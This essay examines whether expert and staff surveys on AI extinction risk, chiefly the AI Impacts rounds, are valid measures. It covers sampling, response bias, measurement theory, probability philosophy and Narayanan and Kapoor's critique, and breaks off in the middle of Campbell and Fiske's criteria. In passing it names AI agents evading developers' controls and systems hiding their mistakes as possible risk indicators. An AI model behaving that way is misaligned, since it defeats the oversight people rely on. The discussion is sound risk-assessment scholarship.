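# The validity of expert and staff surveys on AI risk when no true answer is known

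## What AI risk surveys ask and whom they ask

In expert surveys on AI risk, people who know artificial intelligence well judge how dangerous it is or may become. In one survey, published machine learning researchers estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In another, employees of an AI company say whether its newest model could replace a junior colleague. Companies and governments use both kinds of answers. The company could test its employees' answers within months by giving the model the colleague's work. If AI did cause human extinction, no one would be left to check the researchers' estimates, and no one can run a comparable test beforehand.

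### Ground truth, reliability and validity

A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too high shows 73 kg every time a 70 kg person steps on it. The scale has high reliability, which is the degree to which a measure gives the same answer when repeated under the same conditions. The person's actual weight of 70 kg is the ground truth, which is the correct answer to a question, established independently of the judgements under test. Here, a calibrated scale at a clinic could establish it.

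Validity is the degree to which evidence supports treating an answer as a measure of what its users say it measures. The same measure can be valid for one use and invalid for another. For example, a scale that always reads 3 kg too high shows 73 kg for a dieter who weighs 70 kg. That reading is wrong as a statement of body weight, but the scale still works if the dieter only wants to know how much weight has gone since last month, because the extra 3 kg cancels out when one reading is subtracted from the other.

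Stepping on the scale a sixth time will never reveal the error. Only a comparison with something outside the scale can do that, and for many questions about AI there is no clinic to visit. A survey that produces the same median year after year may be in the position of the scale. (Even the reliability of such a survey is hard to establish, since both the respondents and the state of AI change between one round and the next.)

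### Four kinds of question

Some questions concern present facts that someone could measure, such as whether a model can do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has surveyed 16 of its employees on a question of this sort. Finding the true answer would require a trial in which the model does the job for some months and graders judge the work without knowing who produced it. The survey is a substitute for that trial that takes less time and effort.

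A question about the present is not always measurable, though. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence already exists, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought that no one could ever build it. The questionnaire defined the term as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This definition doesn't specify how wide the range must be or how often the system must succeed. Until someone settles these points, no measurement can show whether the 22.3% are right.

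A second kind of question asks for a forecast that can be checked within a few years. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked about the longest software tasks that AI models would complete with 80% success by the end of that year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public. The true answer does not exist when people respond, but researchers can learn it soon enough to see who came closest.

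Other forecasts resolve too late to be useful, or never resolve. The chance of human extinction from AI is the standard example. The longest-running series of surveys to include it comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists three versions of the question. In the general version, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version specifies human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause, and a third sets a limit of 100 years. Few of today's respondents will be alive to see the third resolve. The general version has no deadline, so no number of years without such an outcome could prove a high answer wrong.

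Even a clear outcome may provide little evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of catastrophe this century, another gives 10%, and no catastrophe occurs. The first expert gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second gave it 0.90, so the evidence would favour the first by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

The last kind of question concerns value judgements. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The answers split almost evenly, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the survey. A survey can record each respondent's preference well or badly, but there is no ground truth about which pace is right. The result is therefore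 much stronger evidence of what researchers want than of what governments should do.

### The people surveyed

Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event on AI and existential risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% before the event to a question adapted from the general version above. The AI researchers who answered the original question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the gap, but other differences may also have contributed. The organisers added the word "unimpeded" to the question and had respondents choose a range instead of giving their own number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

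Published surveys mostly draw on five groups, the broadest of which is researchers who have published AI papers. Organisers can take their names from conference proceedings, so outsiders can see exactly who was eligible. These researchers know how AI systems work, but few specialise in risk, and even fewer have practice in giving probabilities for distant events.

Selected expert panels are smaller, and their organisers decide who qualifies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, reports how 272 international experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. Such a panel can include lawyers, economists or security specialists who would not be on a list of machine-learning authors, but its results depend partly on the organisers' idea of expertise.

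Skilled generalist forecasters, often called superforecasters, qualify through a record of accurate predictions and need no background in AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when models will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the superforecasters' median answer was 2028 and the experts' was 2030, although people sometimes expect superforecasters to be more sceptical about AI progress than specialists.

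AI safety specialists, who work on preventing harm from advanced systems, have usually thought about the extinction question for longer than other respondents. But many entered the field because they already considered the danger serious, so a high average estimate among them is weak evidence of what other researchers would conclude after the same amount of study.

Developers' staff see unreleased models and internal test results before anyone else. Their views become public in several ways, including staff surveys, in which an AI developer questions its own employees about a model's abilities or risks, and interviews. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, has recorded 22 conversations with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released 12 of them by autumn 2026. In these, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind,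 put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, SMARTmania's Czech account of the series, notes that Palisade does not regard the sample as representative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

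An outside expert is a specialist who does not work for the developer whose system or industry is being judged. The groups overlap, because a safety specialist may work for a developer and also publish at the conferences where a survey finds its respondents.

### How the AI Impacts survey works

AI Impacts has surveyed authors of AI papers four times, with nearly identical questions. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The last column of the table gives the year by which respondents in each round thought there was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

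| Round | Publication venues | Respondents | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The organisers invite everyone who published in a given year at six venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR) and whose e-mail address they can find. In 2023 the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The organisers announce the survey in advance, send many reminders and offer about $50 for a completed questionnaire. Before sending out the survey, they have test respondents think aloud while answering the questions, to find out how people understand them.

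Each respondent sees only part of the questionnaire. The organisers show most questions to a randomly chosen 5% to 50% of the sample, which lets them cover more ground without tiring people. In 2023, the extinction question had three versions, and each respondent received one of them. About a quarter of respondents answered the 100-year version, and some readers wrongly concluded that the rest had skipped it. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

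Some critics object to the subject matter. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, on the 2023 round, reported the complaint that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios draws attention away from the harm AI already does through discrimination and loss of privacy. AI Impacts says it is a misunderstanding that the questionnaire focuses on topics like existential risk. Half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before seeing any mention of extinction, even as an example.

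### Who answers and who does not

Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies for the 2024 round, a response rate of 10%. The organisers then removed respondents they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. Neither rate is unusual for a survey of this size. AI Impacts cites Hamilton (2003), who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys but expected about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) had a response rate of 4% in a comparable survey of AI researchers.

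A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who don't respond would have answered differently. AI Impacts can nearly rule out one form of this problem, in which people start the questionnaire and then quit or skip the questions they dislike. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. If the missing people at each step were exactly the least worried ones, the true median would lie at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which was still 5%.

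No such calculation can correct for the people who never answered. In 2024, about 760 respondents gave a probability of 10% or more for extinction or similar disempowerment, and they make up less than 4% of the addresses on the list. Based on the response counts alone, the share of all invited researchers who hold that view could be almost anything. The case for the survey therefore depends on indirect evidence that respondents resemble non-respondents, and nearly all of that evidence dates from 2023.

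The most useful evidence on whether worried researchers were more likely to respond comes from respondents with little interest in the subject, whose answers should then be lower. AI Impacts looked at those who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines and found a median of 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Only 10.3% of respondents described the subject as a particular interest, which puts a rough ceiling on the share of safety specialists. This is good evidence that the most worried researchers did not produce the 2023 median, but it also makes the 5% figure harder to interpret. The agreement could mean that the view is widespread, or that people write 5% when a small but respectable number seems called for.

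Demographic differences in response rates may have biased the results in more than one direction. Women replied at about 66% of the base rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the population surveyed. Researchers with a first degree from Asia replied at 84% of the base rate. Those who did reply gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so the group's underrepresentation probably lowered the headline figure.

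Some people also decline on principle. In 2024 the organisers gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Twelve out of many thousands used it, and two of those twelve wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Twelve volunteers are not enough to estimate how common such objections are. AI Impacts concedes that it could do more, for instance by paying some invited researchers much more than $50 and checking whether the extra respondents answer differently. That experiment would be more informative than all the indirect evidence combined.

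Leading AI companies now publish less at the six venues used to draw the sample, so their researchers are probably under-represented, as the report's authors acknowledge. The survey mainly records the views of outside experts, which cannot stand in for those of developers' staff.

### What the researchers answered in December 2024

The median answer to the general extinction question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, with 1,489 respondents, Portfolio gives a mean of 18.2% and reports that 51% of researchers answered 10% or more and 26% answered 25% or more. Richard Hanania's essay *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the same median, with a quarter of the researchers at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. SMARTmania also has the same median and mean. All these accounts go back to a single report, so their agreement shows only that the journalists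 and the essayist copied it correctly.

Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". The spread of answers at least partly supports him, since the upper quartile is 25 times the lower. A reader who remembers only the median will wrongly assume there is a consensus. The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high answers, some up to 100%.

The median for the general question doubled in little more than a year, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but this may overstate the change in opinion. The mean rose far less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. In 2024, 51% of answers were 10% or above, so the median would have been under 10% if some two dozen respondents had chosen a lower number. The response rate also fell by a third between the rounds,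 and part of the change may come from who replied. The share of answers above a fixed threshold is a better guide to changes in opinion than the median, provided that the same threshold is available for both years.

The forecasts of AI progress moved in the same direction. In 2016, researchers gave even odds that high-level machine intelligence would arrive within 45 years. By 2024, that had fallen to 18 years, or 2042. The date depends heavily on wording, though, and researchers asked about the automation of all occupations gave 2098 instead.

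Most respondents worried more about other harms from AI than about extinction. When asked about the next thirty years, 83% said that AI helping to spread false information, such as deepfakes, warranted substantial or extreme concern, while 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46% of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question. These results are consistent with the 10% median, because a person can think a catastrophe has a one in ten chance and still worry more from day to day about something nearly certain. Support for more AI safety research was still broad, at 72%.

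It is also unclear which outcome respondents had in mind, because the question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges that it cannot tell how much of the probability belongs to each. Some write-in comments described outcomes other than extinction, which suggests that literal extinction may account for a small part. Headlines that report a 10% risk of extinction therefore overstate what the researchers said. The answers also show what people who write AI papers thought in December 2024, 21 months before publication and before the models and incidents of 2025 and 2026.

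## Validity when no true answer is available

### The inference to belief and the inference to risk

If the median researcher gave a 10% probability of extinction or disempowerment, concluding that the risk is about 10% takes two inferences. The first is from the survey answers to what AI researchers believe, and the second is from their beliefs to the size of the risk. Clear wording and a representative sample support the first inference, but the second also requires a reason to think that researchers can judge the risk.

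In 1897 the physicist Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, based on the rate at which it loses heat. If a survey at the time had questioned physicists who accepted his calculation, and all of them had replied honestly, it would have recorded their beliefs almost perfectly. Their answers would still have been wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, because the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin had assumed that heat travels through the Earth's interior only by conduction, but slow movements of the rock carry much of it. Better sampling or clearer questions could not have exposed the mistake, because all the respondents accepted the theory that contained it.

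Experts sometimes make clear that their probability estimates are rough beliefs, not measurements. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, told the BBC that a 10% probability of doom was "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Some uses of a survey require only that it accurately measure what respondents believe. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites the AI Impacts results against the theory that AI companies talk about extinction to boost their share prices or win favourable regulation. He points out that researchers without ties to the big companies are worried too. If the survey captures those researchers' beliefs, it supports his point even when the beliefs are wrong.

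Survey answers can also fail to show what respondents believe. In the 2024 round, the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of all occupations being automated was 56 years later than their corresponding date for high-level machine intelligence. The two questions are nearly the same, so the two dates cannot both express what researchers as a group believe. Many respondents may have had no settled belief until they were asked.

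### Constructs and the relations around them

Most of the theory of validity comes from psychological testing, where researchers have a similar problem because they can't directly observe how anxious a person is. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a test's developers should investigate before publishing it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained the reasoning behind the committee's main innovation, the concept of construct validity.

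In the simplest kind of validation study, an investigator gives people a test, independently measures the outcome of interest for the same people, and calculates the correlation between the two. Criterion validity is the agreement between a measure and an outcome that everyone accepts as correct. Anxiety has no such outcome because it is a construct, a quantity that no one can observe directly and that researchers infer from several indicators.

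Cronbach and Meehl proposed stating how the construct should relate to other things and then testing those relations. They called the set of relations a nomological network, from the Greek for "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*). A theory of anxiety might predict that scores rise before an exam, fall after successful treatment and go together with a faster pulse. If the predictions hold, they support both the test and the theory. If one fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault, and the failure alone does not show which. At least some of the relations must involve things that people can observe, because otherwise nothing could count against the theory.

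For AI risk, it matters which construct the survey is supposed to measure. If the construct is belief, it is easy to predict what the answers should be related to. Researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 25% should support more spending on safety than those who put it at 1%, and they should be more reluctant to do work that they think speeds AI up. A study could test these predictions, and also whether different ways of asking give the same answer.

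If the construct is the risk itself, it is much harder to say what should rise and fall with it. Plausible candidates include how often AI agents evade their developers' controls and how well safety training works. But no accepted theory says how much the probability of catastrophe rises when such evasions double, for example. A researcher who answers 1% and one who answers 25% can both accept every incident report from 2026 without contradicting the evidence. Until a theory rules out some combinations of risk estimate and incident record, the network around the risk will have very few links to anything observable.

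Psychologists often neglect validation too. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. Psychologists at least have many people to test and outcomes they can observe within a few years.

### Validity as an argument for a use

Later theorists shifted attention from the test to how people use it. In his 1989 chapter *Validity*, the psychologist Samuel Messick treated validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on test scores. He named two general threats to validity: a measure may leave out part of the construct, or it may pick up something that does not belong to it. If a government used the AI Impacts question to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, the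 question would leave out a disaster that kills a billion people but from which humanity recovers. The answers would also partly reflect respondents' preference for round numbers.

Michael Kane turned this approach into a procedure, which he set out in *Validation* (2006). The person who wants to use the scores writes down every inference between the raw answers and the final decision, and then looks for evidence on each. Applied to the 2024 AI Impacts survey, his four steps look like this:

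| Step | What the user assumes | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The number a respondent entered is their considered judgement | Similar questions produced very different answers |
| Generalisation | The 1,580 respondents resemble other AI researchers | About 10% of those invited replied |
| Extrapolation | Researchers' judgement comes close to the actual risk | There is no outcome or accepted theory to compare it with |
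| Decision | A risk of this size justifies a particular policy | The policy's costs and effects are also uncertain |

Inferring a group's beliefs from its survey answers involves scoring and generalisation, while inferring the level of risk from those beliefs requires extrapolation. AI Impacts could greatly improve its sample without making that extrapolation more reliable.

How much evidence a user needs depends on the use. A research funder deciding whether AI risk deserves a few grants can rely on the weak extrapolation that researchers would probably not be this worried if the risk were negligible. A government that wants to stop the training of new models needs much stronger evidence. One weakness of Kane's approach is that users write the argument themselves, so they can make a poor measure look good by claiming very little for it. For AI risk, that may be an advantage, since press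 reports tend to claim too much.

### Validity as a causal link

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden thought that this tradition had made validity too complicated. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), they proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and mercury expands as it warms. On this account, correlations may be evidence that a test is valid, but they are not what makes it valid.

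A researcher's belief may well meet these conditions, provided they held it before being asked. The risk of catastrophe meets them less easily. All respondents in one round of a survey are judging the same world, so a difference in the risk cannot explain why one answers 1% and another 25%. The gap must come from something about the respondents, such as what they have read or how they handle uncertainty.

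Even if survey answers are wrong about the level of risk, they could still track changes in it. For example, if new AI systems became better at hiding their mistakes, a catastrophe would be more likely, and researchers who work with the systems might notice and raise their estimates. No one has shown that this happens. The median estimate rose between 2023 and 2024, but alarming news coverage could have caused the rise while the danger stayed constant.

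### Whether there is a probability to measure

Borsboom and his colleagues require the attribute to exist, and some probability theorists would say that this one does not. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti wrote in the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974) that "probability does not exist". He meant that a probability exists only as a person's degree of belief. He required only that a person's degrees of belief be coherent, meaning that they must not commit the person to a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

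For example, suppose a researcher gives a 10% probability to an AI catastrophe this century and a 95% probability to no catastrophe, and treats these figures as fair prices. She pays $10 for a ticket worth $100 if the catastrophe happens and $95 for a ticket worth $100 if it does not. She has spent $105 and will receive $100 either way. (If the catastrophe is extinction, she could not collect on the first ticket, so such bets are more useful in theory than in practice.) She can remove the certain loss by lowering the 95% to 90%. But 1% and 99% would also be coherent, as would 25% and 75%, and de Finetti has no further standard that makes one of these pairs correct.

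On this view, there is no true level of risk to infer from the answers. An organiser can still catch some mistakes, because it is incoherent for a respondent to give a higher probability of extinction within ten years than within a hundred. But if two respondents are each coherent, there may be no grounds for criticising either of them, even when their probabilities differ by a factor of 25.

De Finetti could also explain why people usually agree about coins and car accidents. Suppose two people think that the order of a series of tosses doesn't matter, and neither rules out any long-run frequency of heads in advance. As the tosses accumulate, their predictions will both move towards the observed frequency, and therefore towards each other. There is no such series for human extinction, so people can disagree about it indefinitely without anyone being irrational.

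Other philosophers hold that some probabilities exist independently of what anyone believes, such as the chance that a radium atom will decay in the next hour. David Lewis argued in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) that people who know such a chance should match their degree of belief to it. If an AI catastrophe has a chance in this sense, researchers can be right or wrong about it. But that chance depends on what companies and governments do, and they may act on the estimates. If a high estimate leads to effective regulation, the chance falls. One reader of Hanania's essay suggested that some optimistic forecasts already assume a ban or strict limits on the technology. A respondent who says 1% for this reason may think that unregulated AI would be very dangerous. Answers to a question that does not specify future policy therefore mix estimates of several different chances.

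A third view is that a body of evidence supports a hypothesis to some degree, whether or not anyone has worked it out. John Maynard Keynes defended a version of this view in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), and Timothy Williamson defended another in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). On this view, two researchers with the same evidence who answer 1% and 25% cannot both be right, even if both are coherent. However, Keynes denied that every degree of support has a numerical value. If the evidence about AI supports only a wide and vague range, an answer of exactly 10% is too precise, even if many researchers give it.

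### What a single number leaves out

Lohn (2026) thinks that the uncertainty about AI catastrophes is mainly ignorance, as opposed to randomness. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, his paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of a six-sided die of which we have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Someone asked for the probability of a star might say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has one. But we know only that between 1/6 and 4/6 of all the faces have a star. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the higher one Plausibility, and the gap between them represents ignorance.

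Lohn divides an expert's view into three parts that add up to 1: confidence that there will be a catastrophe (C), confidence that there will not (N), and ignorance. He then calculates the expert's probability of catastrophe as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. An expert with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75 therefore has the same probability, 25%, as one with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, who is 99.6% ignorant. In a study Lohn cites, a group of concerned experts gave a probability of 25% and a group of sceptics gave 0.1%. He shows that both groups could in principle have had the same C of 0.0005, in which case they would have differed only in N and in their ignorance.

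The ambiguity matters when analysts combine experts' estimates. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen, a standard rule for combining evidence gives 0.03/(0.03 + 0.68), or about 4%. An analyst cannot determine which calculation to use from a survey that asks each person for one number.

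Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. This would help with the inference to belief, because it would show more of what experts think, but it would do little for the inference to risk. Lohn says that policymakers should be as sceptical of these answers as they are of probabilities, and that different rules for combining the answers can lead to strange results.

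### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Even if there is no way to check researchers' estimates, an outsider might still have reason to adopt them, provided that the researchers have evidence that the outsider lacks. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, say that they do not. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

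1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a probability can serve as one only if someone can explain where it came from.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with past observations of similar events, with a reliable theory of how the event would come about, or with personal judgement backed by a good track record.
3. No past events are similar enough to human extinction from AI.
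4. No reliable theory allows anyone to calculate its probability.
5. Personal judgements differ by orders of magnitude, and no track record can show whose to trust.
6. Averaging the judgements does not solve the problem, because forecasters may share the same biases, which probably push the estimates upwards.

They conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. In September 2026 they republished the essay with a new preface, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. In the preface, they say that they do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone and that they generally approve of numerical forecasts. They object to one kind of forecast and its use in public policy. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its panel of AI experts.

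Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the claim about past events is a matter of degree. An insurer can estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, and using a different set of records might change the result by 20%. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these helps to show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

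The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a newer project described by Harford, tries to get around this by having AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People will be able to observe some of the smaller disasters, which might reveal something about the larger ones. The systems put the chance that AI will kill around a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. But titotal gives a good reason to doubt this approach in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend in deaths from AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, and it would describe today's systems, not the future ones people worry about.

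AI risk has no theory comparable to the one used for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help to show how much energy would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on the best current method for AI. Engineers who assess nuclear reactors break an accident down into smaller failures, give each a probability and combine them. This requires listing the main failures in advance, which usually can't be done for AI systems that work in open-ended environments. Experts would also have to estimate many of the probabilities themselves. Some of those estimates can be tested, though, so risk modeling could eventually weaken the fourth premise.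 Narayanan and Kapoor accept that possibility but do not expect it soon.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, as an example of disagreement. After participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave estimates of 12% or above, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to distinguish from it on a graph. The written explanations contained plenty of speculation about how AI might kill people but, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, no quantitative models.

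Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about track records is partly mathematical. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so she might give 1% to an event whose true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show, using a standard logarithmic score, that F is better, if the two answer different sets of questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

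That figure depends a lot on the set-up. If F and G answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough. If all of those questions concerned events with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore easier to detect than the essay suggests. The lack of similar events is a more serious obstacle, because even an excellent record on a thousand unlikely events does not show that a forecaster's skill extends to human extinction.

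The claim that estimates are biased upwards has the least evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and that a high estimate has become a sign of belonging among safety specialists. Both suggestions are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor measure neither effect. They also say there are reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. The sixth premise depends only on the weaker claim that averaging cannot remove a bias everyone shares, which the example of Kelvin's physicists shows.

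### Replies to the argument

A common reply is that governments cannot avoid using an estimate, because leaving AI development alone is also a decision and makes sense only if the risk is low enough. In the simplest calculation, a safety measure is worth its cost if p × r × L is greater than c, where p is the probability of the catastrophe, r is the proportion by which the measure reduces that probability, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and c is the cost of the measure. If the measure costs 0.1% of what the catastrophe would destroy and reduces the probability by a quarter, it is worthwhile when p is above 0.4%. Anyone who accepts these figures but rejects the measure as not worth its cost has in effect assumed that p is no higher than that, even if they never state a number.

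This is correct, but it does not make the available estimates any better. In the example, the AI experts' median of 3% is well above the threshold and the superforecasters' 0.38% is just below it, so the government would need to know which group to believe. If the measure cost a hundredth as much, the threshold would be 0.004%, and both medians would support the measure. The value of r is also uncertain. One reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that policymakers need to know how much an intervention would change the risk, and that for AI it is unclear what would happen without one, since companies already try to make their products controllable for commercial reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of such calculations because, if L includes every person who might ever live, almost any p justifies almost any cost, which they compare to Pascal's wager.

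Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates. For example, measures that make society more resilient to pandemics or cyberattacks would help even if AI never escaped human control. They do not object to cost-benefit reasoning when the numbers have a basis. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* they cite a 2019 report which estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries, and they complain that governments ignored it.

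This approach works well until someone proposes a policy that is good only if the risk is high, such as a halt to the training of more powerful models. Rejecting the halt also requires a view about the risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that they have not tried to quantify probabilities, but they describe their picture of the future as "the median outcome". They also warn that drastic interventions would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A government needs at least a rough idea of how likely each case is to weigh that harm against the harm of doing too little. Anyone who claims to make such choices without probabilities is therefore mistaken, but it doesn't follow that a survey can supply them.

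Another reply tries to use only a very rough lower bound. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that there is at least a 1% chance of superintelligent AI within a decade and that no one can be confident humanity would long survive it. Since people should not neglect credible risks of this size, the essay concludes that AI warrants urgent research and precautions. It avoids much of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism, because the 1% refers to the arrival of a technology and not to extinction, and they accept that forecasts of AI progress can be useful. They would still object that "superintelligent" is too vague for a good forecast. The conclusion is also modest, since it supports research and cheap precautions, many of which they could accept, but leaves open how much freedom or money a government should give up.

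A reader of the 2024 essay objected that if no one can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor have no grounds to say, as they do, that restrictions on AI development would probably increase it. This objection is convincing, because their prediction, at least in that essay, has no better basis in past events or theory than the forecasts they criticise. The objection does not affect their view that those who want to restrict freedom must justify it first. But that view is a political principle, and people who believe that AI companies are endangering others without their consent will put the burden of proof on the companies.

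People also disagree about whether numbers mislead the public. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. Rationalists (members of an online community with a strong interest in probability) often defend such statements as plain reports of a person's uncertainty. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, replies that most listeners are used to probabilities for rain or surgery, which come from a known procedure, and assume that an expert on AI has one too. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint, but it is more a reason to explain where a number came from, which they also recommend, than a reason to withhold it.

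Soon after the essay first appeared, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defended numerical estimates in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, partly because they let people hold forecasters to account. This benefit is limited for extinction forecasts, since no one will be able to score them. But numbers also show where forecasters disagree. If the participants in the 2022 tournament had all written that extinction from AI was "unlikely but possible", they would have seemed to agree, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have lost some of their best evidence.

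## Convergent and discriminant validity

When psychologists have no correct answer to check a test against, they can still compare it with other tests. If a questionnaire and a clinical interview identify the same people as anxious, both probably respond to something real about those people. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods meant to measure the same thing. A measure has discriminant validity if it does not track things it is not meant to measure. An anxiety questionnaire that also gives high scores to anyone who is tired lacks discriminant validity, even if it agrees well with the interview.

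Surveys on AI risk need both convergent and discriminant validity. If the experts who give a high probability of losing control over AI on one questionnaire do the same on another, the survey has good convergent validity. But if those experts also give high probabilities to every other risk on the list, their answers may reflect only general worry or a tendency to write down large numbers.

### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

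In 1959 the American psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to test both kinds of validity at once, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A trait, in their usage, is whatever the researcher wants to measure, such as a person's anxiety or an expert's opinion about one risk. The researcher chooses at least two traits and two methods, and measures every trait with every method in the same group of people. She then calculates the correlation between each pair of measurements and arranges the results in a table. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that there is no linear relation between them.)

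Campbell and Fiske gave four criteria for reading the table:

1. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. These correlations should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They should also be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
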